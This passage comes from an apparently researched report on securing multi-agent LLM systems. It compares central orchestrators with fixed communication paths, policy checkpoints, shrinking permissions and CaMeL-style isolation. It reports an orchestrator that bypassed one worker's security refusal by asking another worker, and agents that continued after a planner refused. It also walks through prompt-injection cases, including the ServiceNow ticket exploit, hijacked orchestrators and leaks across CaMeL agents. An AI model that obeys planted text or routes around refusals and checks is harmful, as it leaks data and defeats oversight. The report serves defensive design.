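A chain can also recover without a coordinator. In one chain of an analyst, a programmer and a tester, a faulty programmer cut the share of problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. The share rose to 75.0% when every agent had instructions to challenge work that looked wrong and an extra agent, the inspector, read and corrected each message. The inspector assigned no work, but it could alter every message the others sent, so an attacker who controlled it would have much of an orchestrator's influence.

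All of this concerns mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that look accidental. A deliberate attack is harder for a judge to handle because the attacker can try to make the wrong answer the most convincing one. The judge might also accept a wrong answer because two workers misled by the same source agree on it.

### One record and one place to stop

When every message passes through a hub, the hub's log contains the whole exchange, which could help a company find out what went wrong. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the opposite situation, in which agents from different organisations delegate work without revealing their plans, tools or prompts. This keeps each organisation's methods private but makes it harder to find faults, check the work and decide who is liable. The paper bases its argument on how the communication standards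 work and does not report an experiment.

People who approve actions may also see only part of a workflow. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* gives the example of a workflow that uses eleven tools, where a screen shows three for one agent and four for another, and no screen shows all eleven. Five agents can also turn what a person would consider one operation into five approval requests. Reviewers get tired and start approving requests without reading them. An orchestrator could show them the full sequence in a single request.

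A single request can leave out important details, though. The same work warns that a label such as "Update customer record" can hide direct changes to a live database. An orchestrator that summarises eleven steps as "Reply to supplier" would save clicks but remove the detail that a careful reviewer needed.

A larger weakness in the argument from record-keeping is that ordinary software can keep the record. In the trials by Barbieri and colleagues, the program that ran the agents logged their queries, reports and requested actions. The logs showed that 13 trials ended with a correct block, four with a report in the wrong format and one with a decision not to act. No coordinating agent took part. The same kind of logging would work in a chain or a mesh.

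An orchestrator's log may even mislead an investigator, because it records what the workers reported, not what they read. After a hijacking like those that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated, the log would show a web reader reporting an error and a code runner receiving a proper order. The investigator would need the original web page to see where the order came from.

Halting the orchestrator may not stop the whole system. The orchestrator assigns no new tasks, but a worker that already has one may carry on, and in some frameworks it can hand the task directly to another worker. Arora and colleagues found that Magentic-One kept calling workers even after its own planner had refused. A switch that cuts off every agent's access to its tools is more dependable, and it works whether or not the agents form a star.

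### When the hub fails

If the office assistant's web reader stops working, employees can still look up customers and send email, but if the orchestrator stops, they can't use the assistant at all. An attacker may therefore want to disable the orchestrator, even without taking control of it.

Overload is one way to do that. If planted material causes each of the four workers to send ten unnecessary reports, the orchestrator has forty extra reports to read and may lose track of the real task. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a version aimed at human approvers. The attacker floods them with requests, or submits a dangerous one on a Friday evening, when nobody will look at it before a time limit expires and the system approves it automatically. Rejecting expired requests instead would prevent the second attack. An orchestrator that approves its workers' actions could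 be attacked the same way, but the paper catalogues threats and does not measure how any orchestrator copes with a flood of requests.

It does cite tests in which agents with too many tools, generally more than 20, chose the wrong one up to half the time. An orchestrator chooses among workers much as an agent chooses among tools, so one with dozens of workers might make similar errors even without an attacker.

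A security measure can also disable the hub by mistake. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that compares each agent's messages with those of its neighbours and of the whole group, then cuts off agents that stand out. They tested it on teams running GPT-4o-mini in which an attacker controlled three agents. On general-knowledge questions without a defence, the attack success rate after three rounds of discussion was 50.3% in a star, 42.3% in a chain and 33.0% in a tree. The detector reduced the star's rate to 22.0%. When the attack involved tools, however, the star did slightly better than the chain, at 43.6% against 48.0%.

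In one case, the detector wrongly flagged the healthy agent at the centre of a star-shaped network and cut its outgoing links. Misinformation from a compromised agent at the edge had already reached the centre, but it could not spread further because the outer agents had no links to one another. Miao and colleagues present this as a case where the layout contained the attack despite the error.

Losing the orchestrator would shut down most working systems. The teams in that study could keep working without their central agent because every agent answered the same question and a majority vote could decide the result. That probably also helps explain why the detector had no effect on accuracy in star networks that were not under attack. The office assistant's workers have different jobs and depend on the orchestrator to assign their next tasks. An attacker who could make a healthy orchestrator's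 messages look abnormal could therefore use the company's own defences to shut down the assistant.

A company could keep a second orchestrator in reserve to take over if the first crashed or was isolated by mistake. The backup would not protect against a message that confuses a model they both use, and it would add another component with access to everything.

### Hidden orchestrators and "internal states"

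Many products do not tell users, or even the worker agents, that an orchestrator is present. Fukui (2026) argues in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* that this secrecy is itself a safety risk. The study consists of 365 runs, each with five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in different roles. Some groups had a visible leader, some had a hidden orchestrator and some had neither. Half of the conditions also included long ethical instructions.

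In the first task, an automated building manager made increasingly abusive demands on the group, ending with an order to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. In the second, the group reviewed a software specification that contained three deliberate errors in most runs. Agents could speak publicly, message particular members or write a monologue that only the researcher saw.

Fukui measured what the paper calls "dissociation" with the formula

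*D* = *z*(*m*) + *z*(*p*) − *z*(*s*),

where *m* is the share of the group's actions that were private monologue, *p* is the number of words on a list of protective terms, and *s* is the number of words on a list of sexual terms. The function *z* converts each figure into its distance from the average run, in standard deviations. With the long ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader, a difference too large to put down to chance.

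The disagreement is over what the score means. Protective words raise it, so a group that spoke up more for a threatened member would count as more dissociated, which is odd in a paper that warns about the loss of protective behaviour. The groups with a hidden orchestrator in fact used slightly fewer protective words, about 141 per run compared with 150 under a visible leader, and about the same number of sexual ones. Nearly all of the difference in *D* must therefore come from private monologue, which was distributed like this:

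| Group, with long ethical instructions | Leader or orchestrator | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
| No leader | – | 6.1% |

The hidden orchestrator's 43.7% may have a simple explanation. It was told that the members did not know it existed and could not directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak in public. Fukui interprets the silence as the withdrawal of a power-holder who cannot be acknowledged, but it could equally be a sensible response to the prompt.

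That explanation does not cover the workers, who had no such instructions and still wrote more privately than members of leaderless groups, so something about the arrangement affected them. They may have been puzzling over the unexplained messages they received, or compensating for a quieter fifth member. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither requires the workers to have been disturbed.

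The software review showed no harm from any of this. Every group, whatever its structure, found at least one of the errors. Fukui concludes that output tests miss a real underlying distortion, but a test that every group passes cannot show whether one exists. The scoring was lenient because it relied on keywords, which appeared in all 60 runs where the specification contained no deliberate errors. The software review was also very different from the task with the abusive building manager, so behaviour in that task may not have carried over.

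The orchestrator in this study edited and redistributed the group's messages at three points in each run, but it did not divide the task, choose which agent acted next or approve anything, which is most of an orchestrator's work. The study also had no attacker and no tool to misuse. Fukui acknowledges that the word lists are the study's most serious weakness, and that the comparison between the orchestrator and its workers was not planned in advance and needs to be repeated.

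The paper's recommendation to disclose the orchestrator is still sensible, for a reason unrelated to internal states. The workers received the orchestrator's edits under the heading "Team policy has been updated", so they could not tell that another agent had written them. An auditor who read only one worker's messages would not have known either.

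## Coordination through fixed paths and a fixed order of authority

The orchestrator that Fukui hid from its workers still edited what they read, so anyone who took control of it could have steered them. Implicit orchestration has no such agent, hidden or visible. Instead, a designer coordinates the components before the system runs by deciding what each may send to which others, and whose decision prevails when two disagree.

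The argument for this design is that every agent with broad privileges gives attackers more to exploit, so coordination should not depend on one. "Implicit orchestration" is not a standard name for the design, and the closest published arguments use other terms. Chopra's *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI* contrasts the "hard guardrails" of formally declared interactions with the "soft" ones of natural-language orchestration. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Honest Agency Through Decomposed Coordination* argues against coordinators that see everything, decide everything and accumulate power over time. It proposes splitting the coordinator into several limited ones, some running on older models, so coordinating agents remain but each has less power.

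### Conductors and choreographers

Programmers had a similar discussion in the early 2000s, when companies were linking their systems through web services (programs that other programs can call over a network). They distinguished orchestration from choreography. Chapman (2002), in *"Orchestration" and "Choreography"*, explained the terms by comparing an orchestra with a dance company. A conductor controls the music during the performance, while dancers follow instructions they learned beforehand from a choreographer, who may not be present.

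Peltz (2003), in *Web Services Orchestration and Choreography*, gives the example of a manufacturer that buys parts through a purchasing agent. In an orchestration, one program on the purchasing agent's side receives the buyer's request, asks three suppliers for quotes and assembles a proposal. In a choreography, each party describes its own part in the exchange, and no single process manages the whole. Barker et al., in *Choreographing Web Services*, similarly write that no one party owns the conversation.

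Peltz's orchestrator, though, was an ordinary program whose author had written every branch in advance. A supplier could send it a false price but could not make it call a new service. The old distinction between orchestration and choreography is about who controls the conversation, whereas security depends mostly on whether incoming text can change the conversation's course. A central orchestrator with a fixed script can therefore be harder to hijack than agents that improvise without one. Implicit orchestration has no central controller, like choreography, but follows a fixed script, like Peltz's orchestrator, and adds a ranking to settle disputes.

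In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) apply choreography to language-model agents. A designer writes one workflow for the whole system, and their software turns it into a separate program for each agent. The workflow names an agent to decide each branch and loop. The software automatically adds messages that tell the other agents what was decided, since they might otherwise wait for a message that never comes. Bollig and colleagues proved that the resulting programs cannot deadlock, meaning that the agents cannot get stuck waiting for one another.

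The proof covers the order of messages but not their content. It also holds when a language model writes the workflow at run time, which the software allows. A hijacked planner could therefore write a workflow that never deadlocks but still sends a customer list to an outsider. For security, someone other than the planner has to set the communication paths.

Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, propose another choreographic language, for agents that act on behalf of different users.

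### Schedulers, fixed turns and negotiation

A system without an orchestrating agent does not necessarily have implicit orchestration. Bernstein's *Deterministic vs. LLM-Based Orchestration* describes a Python program that assigns tasks to coding agents by mechanical rules and never calls a model. Persuasive text in a worker's report therefore cannot make the program call a different agent. But a language model first divides the goal into tasks, and Bernstein's developers warn that the program will carry out even a bad division. A scheduler also controls only when each agent runs. It could enforce implicit orchestration if its designer added a list of permitted messages and a ranking of the agents by authority.

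A fixed turn order constrains agents even less. *Drop The Hierarchy And Roles* (2026) reports an experiment with 25,000 tasks in which agents had little structure beyond a fixed order. They invented their own roles, sat out tasks they were bad at and formed small hierarchies. This arrangement outperformed central coordination, but an agent that is free to choose its role might also accept one that an attacker suggests. Fixed turns did not protect the systems that Triedman and colleagues attacked, because every agent could still read what the others had read.

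In peer-to-peer negotiation, agents decide among themselves who does what. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) describes how two agents can hand a task back and forth endlessly, each waiting for the other to confirm. Wibowo and Polyzos add that an attacker can trigger such loops to use up a system's computing budget. A fixed ranking of agents can end the loop because the higher-ranked agent's answer is final.

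### What the designer has to fix

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) describes a workflow by four design choices. The last column applies them to the office assistant.

| Design choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control graph | Which component may hand work to which | The mailbox agent may hand a draft to a checker and to nothing else |
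| Message graph | Who receives each output | Summaries of web pages go only to the employee |
| Routing rule | How the system picks the next step during a run | An unreadable attachment ends the run and alerts the employee |
| State contract | Who may change shared material, how the system merges changes, and where a run can resume | The records agent may read the purchase table but not change it |

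Removing the supervisor does not by itself make a system's routes fixed, because a group of equal agents can still choose routes as it goes. A system with a supervisor can also have fixed routes. In implicit orchestration, a component may still choose between branches that the designer wrote. However, an agent whose branches lead to every worker is an orchestrator, even if it is not called one.

Beyond the four choices, security requires the designer to decide which tools each component can use and whose veto prevails. The designer also has to limit what messages can contain, because permission to send a price as a number is much narrower than permission to send a paragraph.

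The network-defence system built by Barbieri and colleagues records such limits in a data file for each agent. The file states what triggers the agent, which actions it may request, what confirmation those actions need, what evidence it must supply and how many queries it may run. A designer can install a new agent by adding a file, without changing the programs that start agents and enforce their decisions. A reviewer can read the file to see what an agent may do, without predicting how a model will interpret its instructions.

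### When a worker and a checker disagree

Suppose the mailbox agent drafts a reply to a chair supplier, asking for a delivery date and repeating the quoted price of 89 euros. The agent cannot send the email itself, so it submits the draft with the recipient's address and the email thread.

Another language model, the checker, flags the draft because it contains a price, and prices may be confidential. The checker can only return "clear" or an objection from a fixed list. The draft and the objection go to a policy component, which outranks both agents and is a short program with no model in it. One of its rules lets a reply repeat any figure the recipient sent in the same thread. The program finds 89 euros in the supplier's own email, overrules the checker and releases the draft.

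If the figure had come from a rival's quote, the objection would have stood and the draft would have gone to the employee instead of being sent. If the checker had cleared a draft addressed to someone outside the thread, the policy component would have blocked it. The outcome doesn't depend on how persuasively either agent writes. The designer should also treat a missing answer as an objection, because otherwise an attacker could get a draft sent by crashing the checker.

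Rankings can cause failures even when every component works properly. *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2026) presents a language in which designers rank the participants separately for each piece of information. In its purchase example, the buyer outranks the seller on the item and the seller outranks the buyer on the price. If both name an item at the same moment, the buyer's choice prevails. If each proposes both an item and a price at the same moment, both attempts fail because each outranks the other on one of them. A purchase can also stall because nobody has the authority to supply a value it needs. The paper provides procedures for finding stalls and contradictory outcomes before the system runs.

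In Langshaw, rank matters only when agents make simultaneous attempts. A seller who names the item first binds the buyer to that choice, even though the buyer has higher rank. Similarly, a veto can't prevent an action that has already happened.

Two runs in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* show what can happen without a binding veto. In one, a worker refused to add an unknown entry to a file that controls where a computer sends its network requests, and explained the security risk. The orchestrator then asked a second worker, which called the entry safe and added it. The orchestrator never consulted the two other available workers. In the other run, workers described the danger of something a risky worker had already installed, but they had no permission to remove it.

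The safest arrangement makes approval a condition of the action, so that the software cannot send an email until the policy component releases it. A workflow can easily include a review without this condition. In an introductory example by Bollig and colleagues, a human reviewer's comments go to the agent that writes the final summary, while another agent carries out the plan without waiting for them. Their language can also express a rule that an action must follow a person's approval, but the designer has to include that rule.

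*Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) applies Langshaw to the checkout part of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents. Its software works out which actions the rules currently allow and offers the agent only those. It also rejects values that the agent has no authority to set. The resulting agents worked with Google's sample merchant software, but they ran on ordinary code, so the test did not show how well language models choose among the permitted actions.

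### The rewired office assistant

In a fixed-path version of the office assistant, incoming mail can lead only to a drafted reply, which the software sends after the checks described above. Web text can lead only to a summary on the employee's screen. The records agent and the code runner respond only to what the employee types. The employee picks a worker from a menu, so no model has to route the request.

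| Worker | What it may read | Where its output may go |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader | The employee's request and web pages | The employee's screen |
| Mailbox agent | The employee's request and one email thread | The checker and the policy component, then the sender of the email |
| Records agent | The employee's request and the database | The employee's screen |
| Code runner | The employee's request | The employee's screen |

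One can now recount the source-to-action pairs. Let *r*(*s*) be the worker that reads untrusted source *s*, and *h*(*a*) the worker through which the system takes action *a*. The number of open pairs is

*N* = |{(*s*, *a*) : *r*(*s*) ⇝ *h*(*a*)}|,

where the arrow means that text can get from the first worker to the second, directly or through other components. A worker can always reach itself.

With an orchestrator that relayed everything, both sources could reach all three actions, so *N* was 6. In the rewired version, web text can reach only the web reader, which can't send mail, query records or run code. Email can reach only the mailbox agent. That leaves one pair, from incoming mail to outgoing mail, so *N* is 1.

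Designers have to account for indirect routes because a series of permitted steps can produce a result nobody would have permitted. In O'Reilly's example, an agent with access to a company's quarterly revenue asks a second agent for a chart. The second agent uses an outside service to draw it, which sends the figures outside the company even though each agent stayed within its role as it understood it. A designer who approved each connection separately could easily miss this.

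The count is also accurate only if every untrusted source is listed. If outsiders can write to the database, for instance through an online order form, the records agent reads untrusted text too. A planted entry could then cause further queries, which makes a second open pair. In the rewired assistant, the results of those queries could reach the employee's screen but could not be emailed to a stranger. The leak that Naik and colleagues demonstrated began with text planted in a database table.

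An attack could also pass through the employee. A web page could cause the web reader to include a seemingly useful command in its summary, and the employee might paste it into the code runner. The formula doesn't count this route, because the employee has to act. People face the same danger when they follow instructions from a web page without any AI.

### How a shared transcript brings all six back

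Many systems give every agent the same running transcript so that agents don't have to repeat information. Adding a shared transcript to the rewired assistant would undo the separation, even if the permitted messages stayed the same.

Suppose the web reader opens a page with planted instructions and includes them in its summary, which goes into the transcript. An hour later, the employee asks the records agent for last month's orders. The records agent reads the transcript first, finds the instructions and may run an extra query. The code runner and the mailbox agent are exposed in the same way, and a stranger's email can also reach all three agents through the transcript. Both sources can again influence all three actions, so *N* returns to 6.

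In graph terms, the transcript is another component, with one connection from each worker and one to each worker. Four workers therefore need eight connections, as many as in a star with an orchestrator. Unlike an orchestrator, the transcript has no model that an attacker could fool or that could refuse to pass on a malicious message. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that one malicious entry in a shared environment can affect every agent that reads it.

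The state contract therefore matters as much as the diagram of messages. Each worker in the rewired assistant needs its own history. The company can still keep a complete log for investigators, as long as the agents can't read it. Each worker also needs its own long-term memory, because if the web reader stores a preference that the code runner later reads, that memory is a path between them.

### Agents that could find one another

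ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support tickets, sells AI agents called Now Assist. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how its researcher Aaron Costello had used a harmless agent to exploit more powerful ones in the system.

By default, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team and were discoverable, meaning that other agents could find them and ask them for help. One component managed the flow of work, and another, called the Orchestrator, looked for the most suitable agent for each task. AppOmni believes that most users and even administrators didn't know these components existed.

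Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. This user filed a ticket with planted instructions in its description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, that agent recruited another one, which could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket. It could do this because agents ran with the privileges of the person who started the task, in this case the administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to give a user administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during testing.

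ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was more worrying than an ordinary bug because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

AppOmni had a commercial interest in the problem, since it announced a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents that same month (AppOmni, 2025), and it published no success rates. The case still shows how open paths can arise without anyone choosing them. Whoever deployed the categorising agent might reasonably have thought it could only categorise tickets, but it could also reach every discoverable agent on its team.

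AppOmni recommends fixing the communication paths by dividing agents into separate teams, each containing only the agents that one task needs, so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records. Planted text could then trigger only actions that team can take. AppOmni also recommends that a person review powerful actions before they happen. Both remedies keep the Orchestrator, but the first limits which agents it can find, so the case is better evidence against open discovery than against orchestrators.

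### Malicious content on a permitted path

Fixed paths don't stop an attack that needs only the existing paths. In the rewired assistant, a stranger's email can still influence the reply, and might get the mailbox agent to accept a bad price, promise a payment or reveal something the employee mentioned in the request. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) found that star, chain and branching layouts all remained vulnerable when two harmless-looking pieces of text came together at one compromised agent.

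The designer can reduce the damage by narrowing the path. Limiting the mailbox agent to one thread keeps a stranger from extracting a rival's quote from elsewhere in the mailbox. The policy component can require that replies go only to the sender and contain no attachments, but it can't check whether "we accept your offer" is what the employee wanted. A person would still have to approve any draft that commits the company to something.

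### A compromised component at the top

An attacker who takes over the highest component in a fixed ranking gains final authority, as with an orchestrator, but the possible damage depends on what that component can do. An orchestrator can start actions, whereas the policy component can only release or block drafts that another component wrote. An attacker who controlled the policy component could let bad replies through or block all replies, but couldn't use it to query the database or run a program, because it has no path to either worker.

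The policy component is also harder to take over by sending it text, since it applies fixed rules and doesn't interpret text as instructions. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the program or get access to its settings. Both are possible, but companies have decades of experience protecting ordinary programs against such attacks.

This advantage disappears if the designer replaces the program with a language model to handle subtler cases. A model at the top would read drafts that strangers had influenced, and its decisions would be final. It would have less reach than an orchestrator but would be just as easy to confuse. It might be better to keep a model as the checker, able to block an action, and let only a program or a person overrule it.

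Designers can also divide authority so that no participant has the highest rank on every decision, as Singh and colleagues do with separate rankings for item and price. An attacker who takes over one participant then controls only part of the outcome, but there are more disputes in which neither side prevails.

### The exception nobody planned for

When the third chair supplier sent a spreadsheet that the mailbox agent couldn't open, the orchestrator called the code runner. The rewired assistant can't do that, because its designer removed the path from incoming mail to the code runner. The employee in effect takes over the orchestrator's role, typing separate requests to open the file, find the exchange rate and look up past orders.

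Fixed workflows have long been able to handle exceptions that a designer can foresee. In Peltz's purchasing example, the program tells the buyer if a supplier can't fulfil a request, and it can undo steps it has already taken. For other exceptions, the designer can add a rule that stops the run and alerts a person. Bernstein's developers also accept that a person sometimes has to step in. Their scheduler can't adapt when an agent discovers a new subtask, so someone has to stop the run and make a new plan.

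Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, measured how well models do when they have to plan everything in advance. They took 650 office procedures and ran them under 3,220 different conditions, including some with errors. In one version, a model wrote the complete workflow before seeing any of the actual inputs, and the workflow then ran without further model calls. In the other, the model chose each step after seeing the result of the last. Choosing step by step was more accurate for every model, by these margins:

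| Model | Advantage of choosing step by step (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking | 15.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 8.53 |

The score measured both whether the right tools ran in the right order and whether they had the right effects. The step-by-step version also needed about 23 times as many model calls, averaged over three models.

The 8.53-point gap shows how much worse models are at writing fixed workflows than at working step by step, rather than a loss inherent in fixed paths. Each procedure came with a reference workflow, also fixed in advance, which the researchers ran under every condition to establish the correct behaviour. A good enough fixed workflow could therefore have scored perfectly. For the same reason, the benchmark contains no exception that a fixed workflow could not handle, so it can't show how often such exceptions arise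 in real office work.

The study also suggests a compromise in which a model can propose a new path after an exception, but the company uses it only in later runs. When models revised their workflows after seeing how they had run, accuracy rose by about 6 points on average, even under conditions the models had not seen. A person should review the proposal before the company uses it, because the record of the failed run may contain an attacker's text, and a revision based on it could add the path the attacker wanted.

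### A harmful request passed along

Fixed paths help least against a malicious user. In experiments by Hagag and colleagues, a chain of coding specialists completed more malware requests than a star did, even though no agent could change the route.

A fixed order of authority can help if the first component reads the original request and its refusal ends the run. Later stages should also receive the original request, since a testing agent that sees only finished code has little chance of learning what the code is for. But an agent with more context does not reliably refuse more often, so the designer can't assume a later stage will catch what the first one missed.

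The separation that keeps a stranger's text away from the database also makes it harder for the rewired assistant to detect some misuse by employees. An employee who wants to send colleagues' home addresses to a private account can ask the records agent for the addresses, then start a thread from the private account and paste them into a request for a reply. Both requests look routine, and because the workers no longer share a history, none of them receives both. Rules in ordinary code would have to stop this, for example by limiting how many staff records one person can retrieve or by blocking replies that contain a list of addresses.

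## Keeping an orchestrator and enforcing its limits in code

A company can keep its orchestrator and enforce rules in ordinary code. The orchestrator still chooses the next step, such as having the code runner open a supplier's spreadsheet, but a separate program checks whether that step is allowed before it runs. This keeps much of the flexibility that designs without a coordinating agent give up. If an attacker misleads the orchestrator into requesting a step, the program can still block it.

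### Permitted calls and a rule for each

A company could instead use a second model to check whether each step fits the user's goal. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) got past such checks even when advanced models performed them. The checks failed because "fits the goal" has no firm definition and the second model has access to only part of what is happening.

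ControlValve, a defense for multi-agent systems, borrows control-flow integrity from conventional software security. A program with this property can follow only the paths its designer allowed, whatever data it receives. ControlValve first generates a graph of the calls that agents may make, then a rule for each call describing when it is acceptable. While the system runs, ControlValve checks every call against the graph and its rule.

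The office assistant shows why the graph alone is not enough. To compare the chair prices, the orchestrator called the web reader for an exchange rate and then the code runner for the arithmetic, so the graph has to allow that sequence. A web page with a fake error message and a malicious "fix" would use the same route. The rule for the second call has to distinguish the two cases, perhaps by letting the code runner receive only a number and a currency after the web reader has opened a page. This would let the exchange rate through but block the malicious program.

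Ordinary code can check a rule like that, but a vaguer one, such as "run only programs that the task needs", needs a model to interpret it. ControlValve also generates its rules without worked examples, and some may be too loose to stop an attack or so strict that they block legitimate work. Jha and colleagues argue that safety and functionality fundamentally conflict in multi-agent systems. They do in this example, because the employee and the attacker need the same connection.

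### Coordinating is not authorising

In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) argues that most agent software has no proper step at which an action can be refused. Frameworks such as AutoGen help agents plan and choose tools, then treat the chosen action as permitted. Login systems establish who may act, but not whether a particular action should happen. The mailbox agent's login, for instance, lets it send email even if nobody authorised sending that email to that address.

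Faramesh puts a checkpoint between the agents and their tools. It rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that two differently formatted requests to send the same email look identical. It then checks the action against the company's policy and the current state of the system, and permits it, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. A permitted action gets a signed permit valid only for that action, and the tool rejects any call without one. If the policy is missing or the checkpoint fails, the action does not happen.

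Fatmi works for the lab that makes Faramesh and tested it on one workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. But by the paper's measure, about 7 in 10,000 attempts in normal operation ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these cases to faults and malformed requests that the test software deliberately introduced, but the cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can bypass the checkpoint.

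Developers can add a check within orchestration software, so Fatmi's further claim that refusal there is "structurally impossible" goes too far. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list this software among six possible places for a check. According to their review, a check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to avoid, while one near the database or mail server is harder to avoid but has less information about the reason for a request. In the office example, a check beside the orchestrator would have access to the employee's request, which was only about chairs, whereas a check at the database would receive only a valid query from the records agent. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several layers of checks.

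An orchestrator's decision to call a tool is still only a proposal, but a checkpoint can enforce only the policy it has. Fatmi deliberately does not address whether an action is what the user intended.

### Authority that can only shrink

Once a request has passed through several agents, the checkpoint needs to know whose permissions apply. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes that an agent should have only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain that led to it:

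auth*ₖ* = authority(*p*₀) ∩ authority(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(*pₖ*).

Here *p*₀ is the person who made the request and *pₖ* is the agent *k* steps further along. Each agent adds another set to the intersection, so the authority can only stay the same or shrink.

Suppose an employee asks about past purchases, and the orchestrator passes the question to the records agent:

| Member of the chain | Own permissions | Permissions left at this point |
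|---|---|---|
| Employee | Read purchases, read mailbox, send email, run programs | All four |
| Orchestrator, for this task | Read purchases, read mailbox, send email | Read purchases, read mailbox, send email |
| Records agent | Read purchases, change purchases, read staff records | Read purchases |

The records agent may need to read staff records when it works for the personnel department, but the rule would stop an employee who lacks permission to read them from using the agent to collect colleagues' home addresses. The rule works against malicious users as well as outsiders, and it doesn't depend on a model recognising bad intentions.

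The rule fails if the records agent can act on its own standing credentials. Suppose it logs in to the database with a password that gives it all three of its permissions. When a request for home addresses arrives, the database returns them because the login is allowed to read staff records. The agent has become a confused deputy, because a chain authorized only to read purchases can use everything the agent is permitted to do. To prevent this, Besanson says every tool must apply the chain's reduced authority and ignore the agent's own.

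Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, a type of access token that can carry such limits. The orchestrator could take a token for reading purchases, restrict it to one supplier and a five-minute lifetime, and pass it to the records agent. The agent would have no password that gave it broader access. The database has to be able to check the conditions, though, or they have no effect.

Shrinking authority also does little when everyone in the chain already has the dangerous permission. In the leak Naik and colleagues demonstrated, the manager was allowed to see the social security numbers, so the intersection of their permissions would still include access to those numbers if the orchestrator's permissions were equally broad. The orchestrator would need a smaller set of permissions for each task, and the software would have to check the sequence of actions.

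### When a task needs more authority

Some tasks need additional permissions partway through. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A narrow token would be safer, but it wouldn't cover the next task, fixing a failed build. Asking the user for each new permission may not help much. The paper cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

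One proposal is to give an agent a small baseline of permissions and let it request temporary additions within limits set by its owner. A separate program issues the additions, counts them against a budget and withdraws them when they expire. The agent can't widen its own authority, and its sub-agents inherit its restrictions.

The program would never allow a session to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The cost of a new permission rises as a session approaches that combination. If φ is the share of the three properties that the session would have, the cost multiplier is

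*s* = 1 / (1 − φ).

The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one property and 3 for an agent with two. The program always refuses the third. It keeps a record of the agent's properties after the permissions expire, because the agent may still have the information it read.

This is a proposal without experimental results. The ban would also block the harmless request for office chairs, because that task involves emails from strangers, private purchase records and an outgoing reply. The employee would have to send the reply in a new session.

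### Planning before reading

A system can also commit to a set of actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. In a plan-then-execute design, a model turns the user's request into a list of steps, which the system then follows. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. Instructions planted in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but they can change what the email says.

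*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving each step access only to the tools it needs. If the first step does a calculation and the second sends an email, the system can't send anything during the calculation, even if the input misleads the model.

The drawback is that the plan may not fit what the system finds. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest replanning after a failure. This restores some flexibility but reopens the weakness that Mallick and colleagues exploited in Magentic-One, where a worker's failure report can change the steps. Replanning is safer if the planner receives only a fixed status code, or if the system checks the new plan against the original limits.

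CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a stricter version of the same idea. It splits an agent's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never receives untrusted material. The quarantined model processes that material but has no access to tools.

The privileged model writes the whole task as a Python program. For the chair quotes, the program might fetch the suppliers' emails, have the quarantined model extract each price, and select the lowest. The privileged model refers to each price by a variable name, without seeing its value. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks the company's policies before each tool call. A policy could block an email that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, which a fixed list of steps alone would not do.

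The interpreter also limits the code the model can write. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL accepts only part of Python and does not let agents define their own functions.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its guarantee does not hold when several agents each run it separately. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

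The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original programs because their privileged models never saw the planted text. But the orchestrator put the summary into its written request to the notification agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added an email that leaked the data to the outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

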